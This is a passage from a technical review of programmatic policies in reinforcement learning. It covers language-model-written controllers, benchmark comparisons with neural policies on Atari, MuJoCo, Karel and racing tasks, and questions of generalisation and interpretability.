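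The neural policy, trained with a standard algorithm called PPO, did very badly on HalfCheetah Hurdle and Ant CrossMaze, which Hu and colleagues describe as known to be hard for it. On simpler tasks it kept a small lead. It scored 283 on LunarLander, for example, while DiPRL scored 260. Both reached the maximum of 500 on CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and DiPRL did it with one line:

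```
if −0.16 − 0.31*position − 2.1*velocity
   − 6.6*angle − 2.3*angular_velocity > 0
then Left else Right
```

Hu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the improvement. The share of the blend that the conversion discards is at most 1 − e^(−H), so an entropy of 0.01 means discarding at most 1%. They show that the loss of reward is at most

Δ × (discarded share) / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the largest difference in value between the discarded and retained parts, and γ is the discount factor from the first section. With γ = 0.99, a discarded share of 1% still allows a loss as large as Δ, so the guarantee is weak. It also covers only the choice of structure. The conversion replaces the smooth "if" with a sharp one as well, and a low entropy doesn't make that step any safer.

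The experiments limited programs to a depth of six, so DiPRL had only six structures to choose from and mostly fitted constants. Karel's language, by contrast, has few constants but a huge number of ways to nest loops and conditions. Running a blend of all of these would take a lot of computation, since the amount needed can grow exponentially with the depth of the programs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that if the best strategy for a task needs a loop, DiPRL may produce a readable program that is not the best one.

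## What changes when a language model writes the policy?

The searches in the previous section used almost no information about what a task means. On DoorKey, for example, hill climbing doesn't use the fact that keys open doors. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, including a lot of program code and many descriptions of games and robots. It can write a plausible program at once from a description of the task. Researchers then run the program, put the result into the next prompt and ask for a revision.

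A language model makes it practical to use a general language instead of a small one. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) recalls that Gulwani avoided a general language such as Python for FlashFill because its many functions can combine into programs nobody wants. A language model rarely writes such programs. It produces a program token by token (a token is a short piece of text) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. With 50,000 possible tokens, specifying a 300-token policy would take about 4,680 bits if all tokens were equally likely, but only about 46 if the model gives each token in the policy a probability of 0.9. The hypothesis space is enormous, but the model's strong preference for some programs largely replaces the restrictions the grammar used to impose.

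The guarantee for learning with such a preference holds only if the preference was chosen without seeing the data. A language model trained on the test problems breaks this condition, which makes many of the results below hard to judge.

### Python as a route into a small language

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, kept the small language and used a model only to start the search. Their method, LLM-GS, works on the Karel tasks as follows:

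1. GPT-4 reads a description of Karel's world and of the task.
2. It writes programs in Python, using only functions that match Karel's actions and sensors, and no variables.
3. A converter translates these programs into the Karel language.
4. Hill climbing starts from the best of them and tests up to a million programs in total.

The detour through Python helps because GPT-4's training text contained far more Python than Karel code. For Snake, only 30% of the programs that GPT-4 wrote directly in Karel were valid, compared with 99% of those written through Python. But the best Snake program scored only 0.09 with either method.

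The search begins with 32 variants per step, on the assumption that a good starting program needs only small repairs, and gradually increases the number to 2,048. On DoorKey, GPT-4's programs had one stage for each room and scored about 0.5. The search then repaired their navigation and reached the full score after about 500,000 programs, while the older methods had not done so after a million. Because each program was run from 32 starting positions, the search still took about 16 million episodes.

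Liu and colleagues also tried leaving out the search and asking GPT-4 to revise its own DoorKey programs, with rewards or execution traces as feedback. The improvement stopped within two rounds of 32 programs each.

### Code to Control on Atari games

More recent methods rely on revision and run the Python directly. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on six Atari games. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a complete controller, including its constants. The controller played an episode, and the model revised it after receiving a record of the play. Each run lasted 20 episodes. Other software turned each frame into a list of objects with positions, sizes and velocities, so the controllers didn't process the screen image.

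One early Pong controller aimed the paddle at the ball's current height and held still when the paddle was within 8 pixels of it. It scored −8, and the record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The model then wrote this, in simplified form:

```
target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if   paddle.y < target − 4: move down
elif paddle.y > target + 4: move up
else: stay
```

Here y increases downwards and dy is the ball's vertical movement per step. Suppose the ball is at y = 100 and falling by 3 pixels per step, and the paddle is at y = 106. The old controller would hold still, but the new one aims at 115 and moves down. It scored +18 in the next episode, equivalent to winning 21–3. The rule is still crude, since it always predicts the ball's position five steps ahead, however far away the ball is, and ignores bounces.

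Finding this controller took 7 model calls and 25,312 environment steps. Two other methods scored −17 on the same game: ReAct, in which a language model chooses every move, and PoE-World, which learns a simulator of the game and plans with it. A neural policy trained with PPO for 20 million steps, about 790 times as many as this controller took, scored higher than the programs on Pong, Breakout and Freeway but lower on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby.

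The programs are also fast. Choosing an action took 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 for the PPO network and 1.29 seconds for ReAct.

Each of these program scores is the median of three runs' highest episode scores, so a controller that got lucky in one episode keeps that score. In 72% of episodes, the score was below the run's best so far. This figure would be 82% if 20 different scores came in random order, so the scores didn't climb steadily. The best controller appeared at a median of episode 5, compared with around episode 10 in random order. The model seems to find a good controller early and then mostly fail to improve it.

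Randomness in the game can make revision even harder. Atari tests often include "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) describes turning these off in eight Atari games because the policy code improved more stably without them.

### Fitting the constants separately

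In Flappy Bird, a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The model again wrote the whole controller, which survived to the 20,000-step limit. Learning the controller took 20 calls and 21,419 environment steps, while PPO needed about 2 million steps to play comparably.

Ahmed and colleagues then changed the game's physics in eight ways. All three of their controllers survived four of the changes, including stronger gravity and narrower gaps, without adjustment. Where controllers failed, the researchers kept the program and used a search to refit its constants. This restored full survival in three of five cases. Refitting couldn't fix the controller when gravity was reversed, because that requires a different program.

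In MuJoCo, a simulator for jointed robots, the separation of structure and constants is there from the start. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a list of 14 terms, each of which computes something from the sensors or the clock. The controller is

action = clip( W × terms(sensors, t) )

where W is a table of weights, t is the time step and "clip" keeps each motor command within its allowed range. For HalfCheetah, a running robot with six motors, the terms include the body's angle, its forward speed and sin(0.3t), a steady rhythm. The 14 terms and six motors give 84 weights. A method called Augmented Random Search fits them by trying random changes and moving towards those that earn more reward. The model writes six such lists, and the researchers keep the best fitted controller. The model never revises a list after seeing its reward.

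The table compares this with planners that use a simulator written by a language model (the better of two methods) and with a planner that uses the true simulator.

| Task | Code to Control | Planner, written simulator | Planner, true simulator | Distance moved by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | −69 | 893 | 212.55 m |
| Swimmer | 321 | −11 | 318 | 12.83 m |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 32 | 335 | 3.12 m |
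| Hopper | 1,155 | 57 | 229 | 1.46 m |
| Humanoid | 473 | 299 | 1,861 | −0.44 m |
| Reacher | −9.2 | −7.0 | −6.8 | – |

The programs beat both planners with written simulators on nine of the ten tasks, and the planner with the true simulator on six. Some of these results are less impressive in light of the last column. Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid give a reward for every step that the robot stays up, so a policy can score well while barely moving. The Humanoid controller's return of 472.92 includes 512 points for staying up, so it lost about 39 points on everything else. The robots in HalfCheetah and Swimmer, which have no such reward, did travel.

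It is also unclear how much the model's terms contributed. Ahmed and colleagues note that Augmented Random Search already had a good record on MuJoCo locomotion tasks, but their baselines don't include a version of it without the model's terms.

Indirect evidence suggests that fitting the constants matters. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) introduced PromptPO, in which Gemini 3 Pro writes whole controllers and adjusts the numbers itself. PromptPO did worse than standard reinforcement learning on four of six MuJoCo tasks, where actions are forces on joints. It did much better on four robot-arm tasks where actions are movements of the hand, and needed far fewer interactions there than the neural policies.

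### How much did the model already know?

Pong is one of the best-known video games, and a model's training text probably contains many descriptions of how to play it. The count of 25,312 steps does not include that text, much as a count of the decisions copied from an oracle does not include the oracle's own training.

The prompt helped too. Ahmed and colleagues didn't explain the rules of any game, but the object list used names such as "ball" and "player". The prompt also advised the model to act on where things are going instead of where they are, which is the change that turned −8 into +18. The model still had to apply this advice to the paddle and pick the numbers.

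Renaming the objects would be a simple check for recall. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that models predicting a program's output sometimes repeated a memorised answer when the input had changed, and did so much less when the code had meaningless names. Ahmed and colleagues report neither this test nor one on unfamiliar games, so their results don't show whether the model learned quickly or relied on recall.

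Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill looked at this more directly. In a standard maze task, Gemini reproduced the published map from memory, without internet access, so they drew a new one. They also created NoiseWorld, a set of random 10 × 10 grids. Some kinds of cell may hold the agent in place, send it back to the start, or end the episode with a penalty of 1,000. The policy receives the map but not what each kind of cell does.

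PromptPO matched the best reinforcement learning method on all five grids with far fewer interactions. It did so in its first round of ten candidate programs, before any revision. The programs estimated from experience what each kind of cell does, then ran a standard planning algorithm at every step. So the language model's knowledge of algorithms was useful even in a world that its training data couldn't have described.

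On two of the five grids, matching the best result meant little, because neither PromptPO nor reinforcement learning discovered that the agent had to visit two special cells in the right order before the goal gave any reward. When the researchers explained this rule in the prompt, PromptPO wrote a program that followed it.

PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement learning method in 15 of 19 environments. Most of these environments are public, though, and the model may have seen them in training.

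Other tests on newer games give a mixed picture:

- *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) reports that code policies improved after a few attempts at games the agent hadn't practised, and did better than using a model as the policy in all five categories of game. These programs also extract what they need from the image themselves, which removes one limit of Code to Control. The games may still have appeared in the model's training text.
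- In *Game2Player* (2026), coding agents wrote policies for 50 games, and none was accepted for 7 of them.
- *COvolve* (2026) used a language model to generate environments as well as policies. Policies written directly for the hardest environments consistently failed, and the model needed a series of easier ones first.
- *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) tested models on newly invented games. Models that chose moves directly did poorly, while models that wrote a simulator and planned with it did better.

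*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) takes unfamiliar rules further, with 20 games whose hidden rules can contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. Games like this would be a good test for code policies because prior knowledge would mislead the language model writing them.

### Evolving a lunar lander

A language model can work on a population of programs instead of revising just one. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, had GPT-4o write ten policies for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with three engines. They ran each policy for ten episodes, selected good policies as parents, asked the model to modify or combine them, and repeated the process. An episode counts as a success if its reward is at least 200.

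| Method | Model calls | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch prompts | about 45 | 9.1 | 22% |
| EoH prompts | about 45 | 6.2 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer prompts | about 45 | 66.6 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | about 200 | 143.6 | 70% |
| Neural policy (PPO) | – | 214 | 60% |

FunSearch prompts show the model a series of programs ordered from worse to better, and EoH prompts use five kinds of instruction for creating and changing programs. EvoEngineer prompts add statistics about the episodes, descriptions of failures and hints about the task. The extra information made a large difference, although people supplied some of the solution through the hints.

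Guo and colleagues emphasise the program's 70% success rate, but its average reward is a third lower than the network's. If the success rates come from ten episodes, the program succeeded seven times and the network six. The longer run also appears to have been done only once, while the other results for model-written policies are averages over five runs. The network was probably not strong, since Hu and colleagues' neural policy and DiPRL program both scored well above 214 on LunarLander, although the versions of the task may differ. So far, this is evidence that evolution with a language model can produce a workable landing program, but not that it beats either neural policies or older ways of finding programs.

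An ordinary search over programs in a small language can still outperform a language model. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), a search that builds DSL programs up from small pieces did substantially better than a coding agent using GPT-5.5, while running on one laptop without a language model. The agent reached a normalised score of 0.76, but it tested only about 539 policies per game on average and often settled too early on a narrow idea of the task. The paper also tests a combination in which the agent writes a sketch and the search fills its gaps. The racing experiments divided the work in the same way, except that designers wrote the sketch.

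### Text transformation with a general language

In programming by example, a language model that writes Python avoids some of FlashFill's limits. Given a few examples such as "NY" becoming "New York", it can write a program that contains a table of the states, including ones the user never mentioned.

Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, found that language models were poor at this task when simply given the examples. So they trained one specifically for it:

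1. They started with a small set of programs and inputs.
2. A language model generated many similar ones.
3. They ran the programs to get the correct outputs.
4. They trained DeepSeekCoder, an open model, to predict each program from its inputs and outputs.

The trained model writes many programs for a new task. The system discards those that don't fit the examples and picks one of the rest at random. On a difficult set of text-editing tasks, the chosen program passed every hidden test for 82% of the tasks, compared with 33% for FlashFill in Excel. At least one of the programs was correct for 88% of the tasks, so a better way of choosing could have added up to six percentage points. FlashFill++, a newer system with a hand-designed language, had a correct program among its candidates almost 100% of the time, but its designers didn't report how often it picked that program.

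The model almost never wrote a correct program on the first try. It needed tens or hundreds of attempts, which took a few minutes on a graphics processor. This is faster than blind search through Python but slow for someone filling in a column.

Accuracy also depended on how closely the training tasks resembled the test tasks. A smaller version of the model fell from 76% to 59% accuracy when its training examples came from an easier collection. Li and Ellis recovered about ten points by running the model on unsolved problems from the harder collection and adding its successes to the training set. FlashFill's search for programs that fit the given examples doesn't have this weakness, because it involves no training.

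These results are from 2024, and coding models have improved a great deal since, so the percentages shouldn't be read as current limits. Researchers still combine models with older methods. *ReaComp* (2026), for instance, is about turning a model's reasoning into symbolic solvers for program synthesis.

### What a general language costs

Python policies can use any algorithm, need no hand-built grammar and run without the model that wrote them. In *AutoHarness* (2026), a fairly small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote complete Python policies for 16 single-player text games. The paper compared these programs with GPT-5.2, which used a high level of reasoning to choose every move. The programs did better on three games, worse on five and equally well on eight. Running them cost almost nothing, while the experiments with GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

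In return, designers lose control over what kind of program they get. Unlike a program in the racing language, a Python program can loop forever or fail with an error. This was a small problem for Code to Control, where no controller crashed in 360 Atari episodes. Guo and colleagues ran their programs in a restricted environment as a precaution.

The programs can also grow longer or fill up with useless code. In the published Flappy Bird controller, three of the tests have no effect because both outcomes are to do nothing. Guo and colleagues' best lander has 59 lines. They say that longer evolution shortened the code from 80 lines, but their table lists 30 to 50 lines for the shorter runs.

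Some recent policies are hardly short programs. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) lets coding agents write policies that contain decision trees and regression models fitted to data. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) describes "heuristic learning", in which an agent maintains a whole software system, with tests, settings and notes from earlier matches. Understanding such a policy may require reading a lot of code.

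Proving properties of a policy also becomes harder in general. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a method that can verify arbitrary policies in a general-purpose language. The theorem covers the language as a whole, and many individual programs are still easy to check. The Pong controller, for example, is a few comparisons and one multiplication, and could be written in a small DSL. A NoiseWorld policy is much harder to check, because it learns how the cells behave and makes a new plan at every step.

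## Do programmatic policies cope with new situations better than neural ones?

In the first experiments, programs coped much better than neural networks with out-of-distribution situations, which differ systematically from those seen in training, such as a new race track or a much larger maze. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined three of the best-known experiments. On race tracks and in Karel's grid worlds, they got networks to do about as well as programs with simple changes to the networks' inputs or reward. In a parking task, whether programs or networks did better depended on the measure of success.

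### New race tracks

Verma and colleagues trained programs and neural networks to drive on one racetrack and then tested them on four others. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on every one. On Ruudskogen, the networks drove 3,232 metres on average before crashing, 42 metres short of a full lap.

They also made the engine speed and track position sensors fail at random, because their programs depend on them. With the readings blocked half the time on CG-Speedway-1, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21 metres. With 90% blocking, the distances were 200 and 17 metres. The results on Aalborg were similar (1,477 and 71 metres with half the readings blocked). This test should have favoured the network, which could use 27 other sensors.

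But these networks may have been poor drivers to begin with. On Aalborg, the standard deviation of the network's steering was 0.90, compared with 0.25 for the program. TORCS measures steering from −1 to +1, so the standard deviation can't exceed 1. A value of 0.90 means the network held the wheel more than halfway to full lock for at least three quarters of the race. It still lapped faster than the program, but a car that swerves this much could easily lose control on an unfamiliar bend.

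Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs finished the new tracks mainly because they drove slowly. The PROPEL experiments by Verma and colleagues fit this explanation: their handwritten starting controller averaged only about 10 metres per second and did not crash on any of five tracks.

To test the idea, Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with a more cautious reward:

reward = β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |trackPos|

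With β = 1, this is essentially the reward from the first section. They set β to 0.5, which halves the reward for forward progress and leaves the penalties unchanged. Under the original reward, a car driving straight ahead, halfway between the centre line and the edge, gets more reward for going faster. Under the cautious reward, it gets zero at any speed, and further out it loses more the faster it goes. The car also stops gaining reward from speed at a smaller angle to the track, about 27° instead of 45° on the centre line.

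The table shows average lap times. (G-Track-1 is another name for CG-Speedway-1.)

| Track | Program | 2018 network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 76% of the 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 69% of the 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
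| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | all 4 |

A network can learn to drive on one track and finish another. The four networks that learned to drive on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three tracks in their group, so they didn't need to drive as slowly as the program to finish safely.

The training was unreliable, though. Only about 10 of the 30 networks learned G-Track-1 and also finished G-Track-2. This matters less when simulation takes little compute, since a developer can train many networks and discard the failures. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the results for the original reward come from three networks in the 2018 paper. The new networks may differ from those in other ways, such as training settings.

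The PROPEL experiments provide a larger sample, with 25 runs per method. Verma and colleagues trained on each of five tracks and tested on the other four, which gives 20 pairs of training and test tracks. In 10 of these pairs, most of the programs finished the test track, compared with only 2 pairs for the networks. However, eight of the pairs involved training on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, which most of the networks never learned to finish. In the other 12 pairs, most of the programs finished in 5 and most of the networks in 2. When both finished, the networks were faster. For example, after training on Aalborg, they completed G-Track in 91 seconds, compared with 201 for the programs.

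Speed explains part of this pattern. Programs trained on G-Track averaged 34 metres per second there, and most crashed on every other track except E-Road. Programs trained on Alpine-2 averaged only 14 metres per second on G-Track, and most finished three of the four other tracks. But most crashed on Ruudskogen, so learning to drive slowly didn't always help. Most programs trained on Aalborg also crashed on Alpine-2, which the 2018 program had finished. The original result therefore seems to depend on the program as well as the language.

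### Larger Karel grids

Trivedi and colleagues trained policies on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids and tested them on 100 × 100 grids. Each table entry gives the score on the small grid, then on the large one.

| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorners | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.45 → 0.00 |
| Network that sees the whole grid | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 |
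| LSTM with the program's sensors | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.32 → 0.02 |
| Simple network with the program's sensors and its last action | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The first three rows come from Trivedi and colleagues. The network in the second row can't accept a larger grid as input, so they retrained it from scratch on the large grids. Its zeros show that it couldn't learn on those grids, not that it failed to transfer what it had learned. They also tried a network design that accepts both sizes, and it scored no higher than 0.02 on any of the large grids.

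LEAPS did well when its program contained the right loop. The staircase loop shown earlier, for example, works on a staircase of any length. But a program can fit its training grids too closely, just as a network can. In TopOff, Karel must add a marker wherever the bottom row already has one. The small grids had three such places on average, and LEAPS produced a program that adds a marker three times, which isn't enough on a large grid. Its Harvester program was a list of actions with no loops, and it scored zero.

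Rajabpour and colleagues added the last row of the table. They gave a small network the same four yes/no sensors that the programs use, three for walls and one for markers. These sensors can give the same readings whether Karel is climbing or descending a staircase, so a policy that uses only the current readings can't determine which way to go. The researchers solved this by adding Karel's last action to the input. Their network matched or beat LEAPS on all five tasks, on both small and large grids.

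This result is convincing, but it also makes the two kinds of policy harder to distinguish. Four yes/no sensors and five possible last actions make only 16 × 5 = 80 different inputs. If the network always takes its most probable action, an 80-row table can describe everything it does, and someone could rewrite that table as a program. In effect, the researchers applied a restriction from the program language to the network. This restriction also means that a large grid gives the network few inputs it hasn't seen before, because a corridor produces the same sensor readings whether the maze is 8 or 100 cells wide.

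On the large grids, the network failed only on Harvester, perhaps because remembering one action is not enough for visiting every cell. A program with nested loops has more memory, because its current position in the code records what it was doing. LEAPS is also a fairly weak method to compare against. Plain hill climbing, described earlier, found programs with full scores on TopOff, FourCorners and Harvester on the small grids, so the table probably understates what Karel programs can do.

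Trivedi and colleagues also tested new arrangements of markers on grids of the original size. TopOff has nine places for a marker, so there are 2⁹ = 512 arrangements. After training on 5% of these, LEAPS scored 0.67 over all the arrangements, and the network that sees the whole grid scored 0.13. In Harvester, the same restriction reduced LEAPS's score from 0.45 to 0.01 and the network's from 0.90 to 0.04. The score of VIPER, which learns a decision tree from a neural oracle, fell only from 0.51 to 0.44.

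The Harvester results are hard to interpret. Harvester's 36 cells allow about 69 billion arrangements, and 5% of them is still 3.4 billion, far more than any of these methods would see in training. If the researchers picked the 5% at random, the restriction should have made almost no difference. The large drops may therefore come from chance or from the way they picked the arrangements.

### Tighter parking spaces

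Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize*, studied a car that has to leave a parking space between two other cars. In training, the distance between those cars was 12 to 13.5 metres, and in testing it was 11 to 12. The policy was a finite state machine, whose modes and switching rules the search had learned:

1. Drive forward and to the left until the car in front is 0.31 metres away.
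2. Reverse to the right until the car behind is 0.33 metres away.
3. Repeat both steps until there is room to leave.
4. Drive forward and to the right until the car is parallel to the lane.

In a tighter space, the car just goes back and forth more times. The state machine succeeded in all 1,000 test runs, while a network that had done well in training mostly failed. Training the network on tighter spaces helped at first, but as the range widened further, it did worse in both training and testing.

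The networks also coped with the new conditions on four of Inala and colleagues' eight tasks. In one of these four, a policy that had learned to swing up a pendulum of 1 to 1.5 kilograms had to handle weights of up to 5 kilograms. The networks had more trouble when a task required repeating a movement more often than in training, which is where a loop should help most. The two methods learned from different information, though. The state machine imitated a teacher that planned with a model of the car's motion, while the network learned by trial and error.

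The published result was the best of five runs, selected by training performance. Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the parking experiment, tested each policy on 100 starting positions, and reported every run.

| | State machines (30 runs) | Networks (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in testing | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 training cases | 2 | 6 |
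| Policies that solved all 100 test cases | 2 | 0 |

On average, the networks did slightly better in the tighter spaces. But a developer who trains several policies would normally keep the one that does best in training. A state machine chosen this way would also have solved every test case. Six networks were perfect in training, but none was perfect in testing. So I would count parking as a win for programs, although only two state machines support that conclusion.

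With a success rate of 2 perfect runs in 30, a set of five runs would include at least one perfect policy only 29% of the time. Inala and colleagues may have been somewhat lucky, or the repeated experiment may have been less successful at training state machines.

### Is it the program that helps?

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that much of the advantage earlier papers attributed to programs comes from other differences, such as programs using fewer inputs. A network that receives 29 sensor readings can learn to rely on a coincidence in its training data, such as a reading that happens to precede every left turn on one track. The racing program uses only two sensors for acceleration, so there are fewer coincidences it could rely on.

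The Karel results support this explanation but also show that fewer inputs aren't enough. The LSTM had the same sensors as the program and still did badly, even on some small grids. Rajabpour and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training LSTMs, and their own network was much simpler than the LSTM. They didn't try fewer inputs in TORCS, where the cautious networks still received all 29 sensors.

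Rajabpour and colleagues also suggest that programs generalise partly because their training is worse at maximising reward. A network that finds the fastest way round an easy track may never learn to slow down. They conjecture that the racing programs would also crash on new tracks if the search could find faster ones. The decision trees from PROPEL offer some support for this, since they were faster than the PID programs on their training tracks and transferred less well. But the trees still transferred better than the networks, and could equally have done worse than the PID programs because of their form. A direct test would be to look for faster PID programs and see whether they crash more often on new tracks.

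If these explanations are right, a small language is still useful because it can supply the restrictions without anyone having to find them separately. The search for a racing program selected the sensors automatically, but the researchers who built the Karel network had to know which sensors to keep and that the last action was worth adding, and part of this knowledge came from the program language.

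There is also evidence that program structure helps when both kinds of policy receive the same inputs. In the studies by Silver, Zhu and their colleagues described earlier, networks that received inputs from small programs or from users' instructions still did worse in most tests than policies with program structure. Both studies trained on few demonstrations, whereas Rajabpour and colleagues' Karel network had two million steps of practice. Program structure probably matters most when data is scarce, and extensive practice with well-chosen inputs can probably make up for its absence.

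### A maze that needs an algorithm

Despite their criticism, Rajabpour and colleagues think programs can generalise in ways that networks can't. They say the usual tests don't show this because they don't require the kinds of computation that are hard for networks to learn. Some algorithms, for example, need a queue, which is a list where items leave in the order they arrived.

As an example, they built SparseMaze. In Karel's usual maze, a policy can follow the wall on its right until it finds the goal, without remembering where it has been. SparseMaze has corridors two cells wide, so there isn't always a wall beside the agent, and following one may not lead to the goal. The researchers trained policies on 20 × 20 mazes and tested them on 100 × 100 ones.

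The neural policy used a GRU, a type of network with memory. Over 30 training runs, it scored an average of 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones, where 1 means it always reached the goal. To find a program, the researchers used FunSearch, the evolutionary method from the previous section, with Qwen 2.5-Coder as the language model. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced a Python program that scored 1.00 on both sizes.

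The program uses breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths:

1. Put the starting cell in a queue.
2. Take the first cell out of the queue. If it is the goal, return the path that led there.
3. Otherwise, add each open neighbouring cell that isn't yet on the list of visited cells, along with the path to it.
4. Return to step 2.

The search reaches every cell one step away before any cell two steps away, and so on, so the first path it finds to the goal is one of the shortest, whatever the size of the maze. Nothing in the code depends on the mazes being 20 cells wide.

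But this experiment is a weak comparison between programs and networks. The FunSearch result comes from a single run, and breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm that almost certainly appeared many times in the language model's training data. The prompt also explained how to read the positions of all the walls and the goal, and the program uses both. The network apparently sensed only the cells around it, as in the other Karel experiments, so it had to explore the maze, while the program could plan the whole route before moving.

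Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells. The search often examines a cell in one corridor and then a cell in another. This requires no movement if the map is in memory, but an agent that had to walk to each cell would spend most of its time going back and forth.

They call the experiment a proof of concept, and it shows that a program can express a method that works on mazes of any size. It remains unclear whether a network would fail at the same task. A fairer test would give both policies the full map, or let both see only nearby cells and let the program keep a record of where it has been. In the second case, the program would need a different algorithm, such as one that follows a path until it reaches a dead end and then backtracks.

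## Can people understand the programs?

Researchers often call programmatic policies interpretable, but few have tested whether people understand them. The word also covers several abilities that don't always go together. Someone who reads a policy may want to:

- predict what the agent will do next;
- explain something it has already done;
- find a fault before it causes trouble;
- change the behaviour without breaking something else.

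Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) is the usual reference for this ambiguity. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses Lipton's notion of simulatability, which means that a person can work through a model's calculations. This could mean following the steps that lead to one action, or reading the whole model. A balanced decision tree with 127 tests uses only seven of them to choose an action, so explaining a past action is quick, but someone looking for faults may have to read all 127. Lipton pointed out that a small neural network can be easier to read in full than a very deep tree.

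Even a tiny program can be easy to follow and hard to understand. In MountainCar, a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it is fast enough to climb out. Kohler and colleagues print a policy that gives each action a score and picks the highest. Here it is with names for the inputs and actions, which the original only numbers:

```
push left  =  0.969*position − 30.830*velocity + 0.575
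coast      = −0.205*position + 22.592*velocity − 0.63
push right = −0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
```

Anyone with a calculator can predict what this policy will do, but the strategy isn't visible in any of the nine constants. Subtracting the first line from the last shows that "push right" scores higher than "push left" when 39.07 × velocity is greater than 0.52 + 1.73 × position. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, this is true for any velocity above −0.009, where velocity ranges from −0.07 to 0.07. So the policy is roughly to push the car the way it is already moving.

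### Printing the program as evidence

The early papers mostly offered the program itself as evidence that it was interpretable. Verma and colleagues say that their policy language and sketch characterise what they consider interpretable, which makes every program in the language interpretable by definition. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, report that nobody had systematically evaluated how interpretable such policies are, probably because a study would need participants who can program. They also point out that a neural network is a program too, in a language for adding layers and nodes, so being a program isn't enough to make a policy interpretable.

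Newer papers haven't changed this much. Guo and colleagues name two measures of interpretability for their lunar lander, lines of code and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code), but report only the number of lines.

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, learned programs that choose between standard rules for scheduling factory jobs. One program uses the rule "most work remaining" if

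1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

The letters stand for five measures of the factory's state. AM, for example, is the share of machines that are available. The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain the program and found that ChatGPT could identify which measures matter most. But a large weight affects which rule the program picks only if its measure varies enough. If ST hardly changes during a working day, its weight of −1.84 has almost no influence, and the program text doesn't show how much ST changes.

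Hu and colleagues write that large programs are hard for people to understand, and they limit theirs to a depth of four. If this means four levels of conditions, a program can still contain 15 conditions and 90 constants.

### Running time and size

Studies with people are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues proposed two substitutes in 2025. They use the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and the size of its code in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

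They copied neural policies into about 40,000 simpler ones, including decision trees, small networks and weighted sums like the MountainCar policy. Then they "unfolded" each policy into plain Python, writing out every multiplication and comparison, and measured the resulting program.

An earlier paper, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), shows why the unfolding matters. It introduced INTERPRETER, which copies a neural policy into a decision tree and converts the tree into Python. In its table of running times, the Python programs took about 8 microseconds per action on average, while the trees took 236 in a standard software library. (The text gives 79 microseconds for the programs, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) The conversion made the policies about 30 times faster, but the difference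 came from the software, not from how hard the policies are to follow.

After unfolding, trees ran faster than networks. This agrees with user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations, although those studies involved classifying data, not controlling an agent. Some networks had smaller code than trees. No type of policy balanced reward and simplicity best on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander, and a tree did best on Pong.

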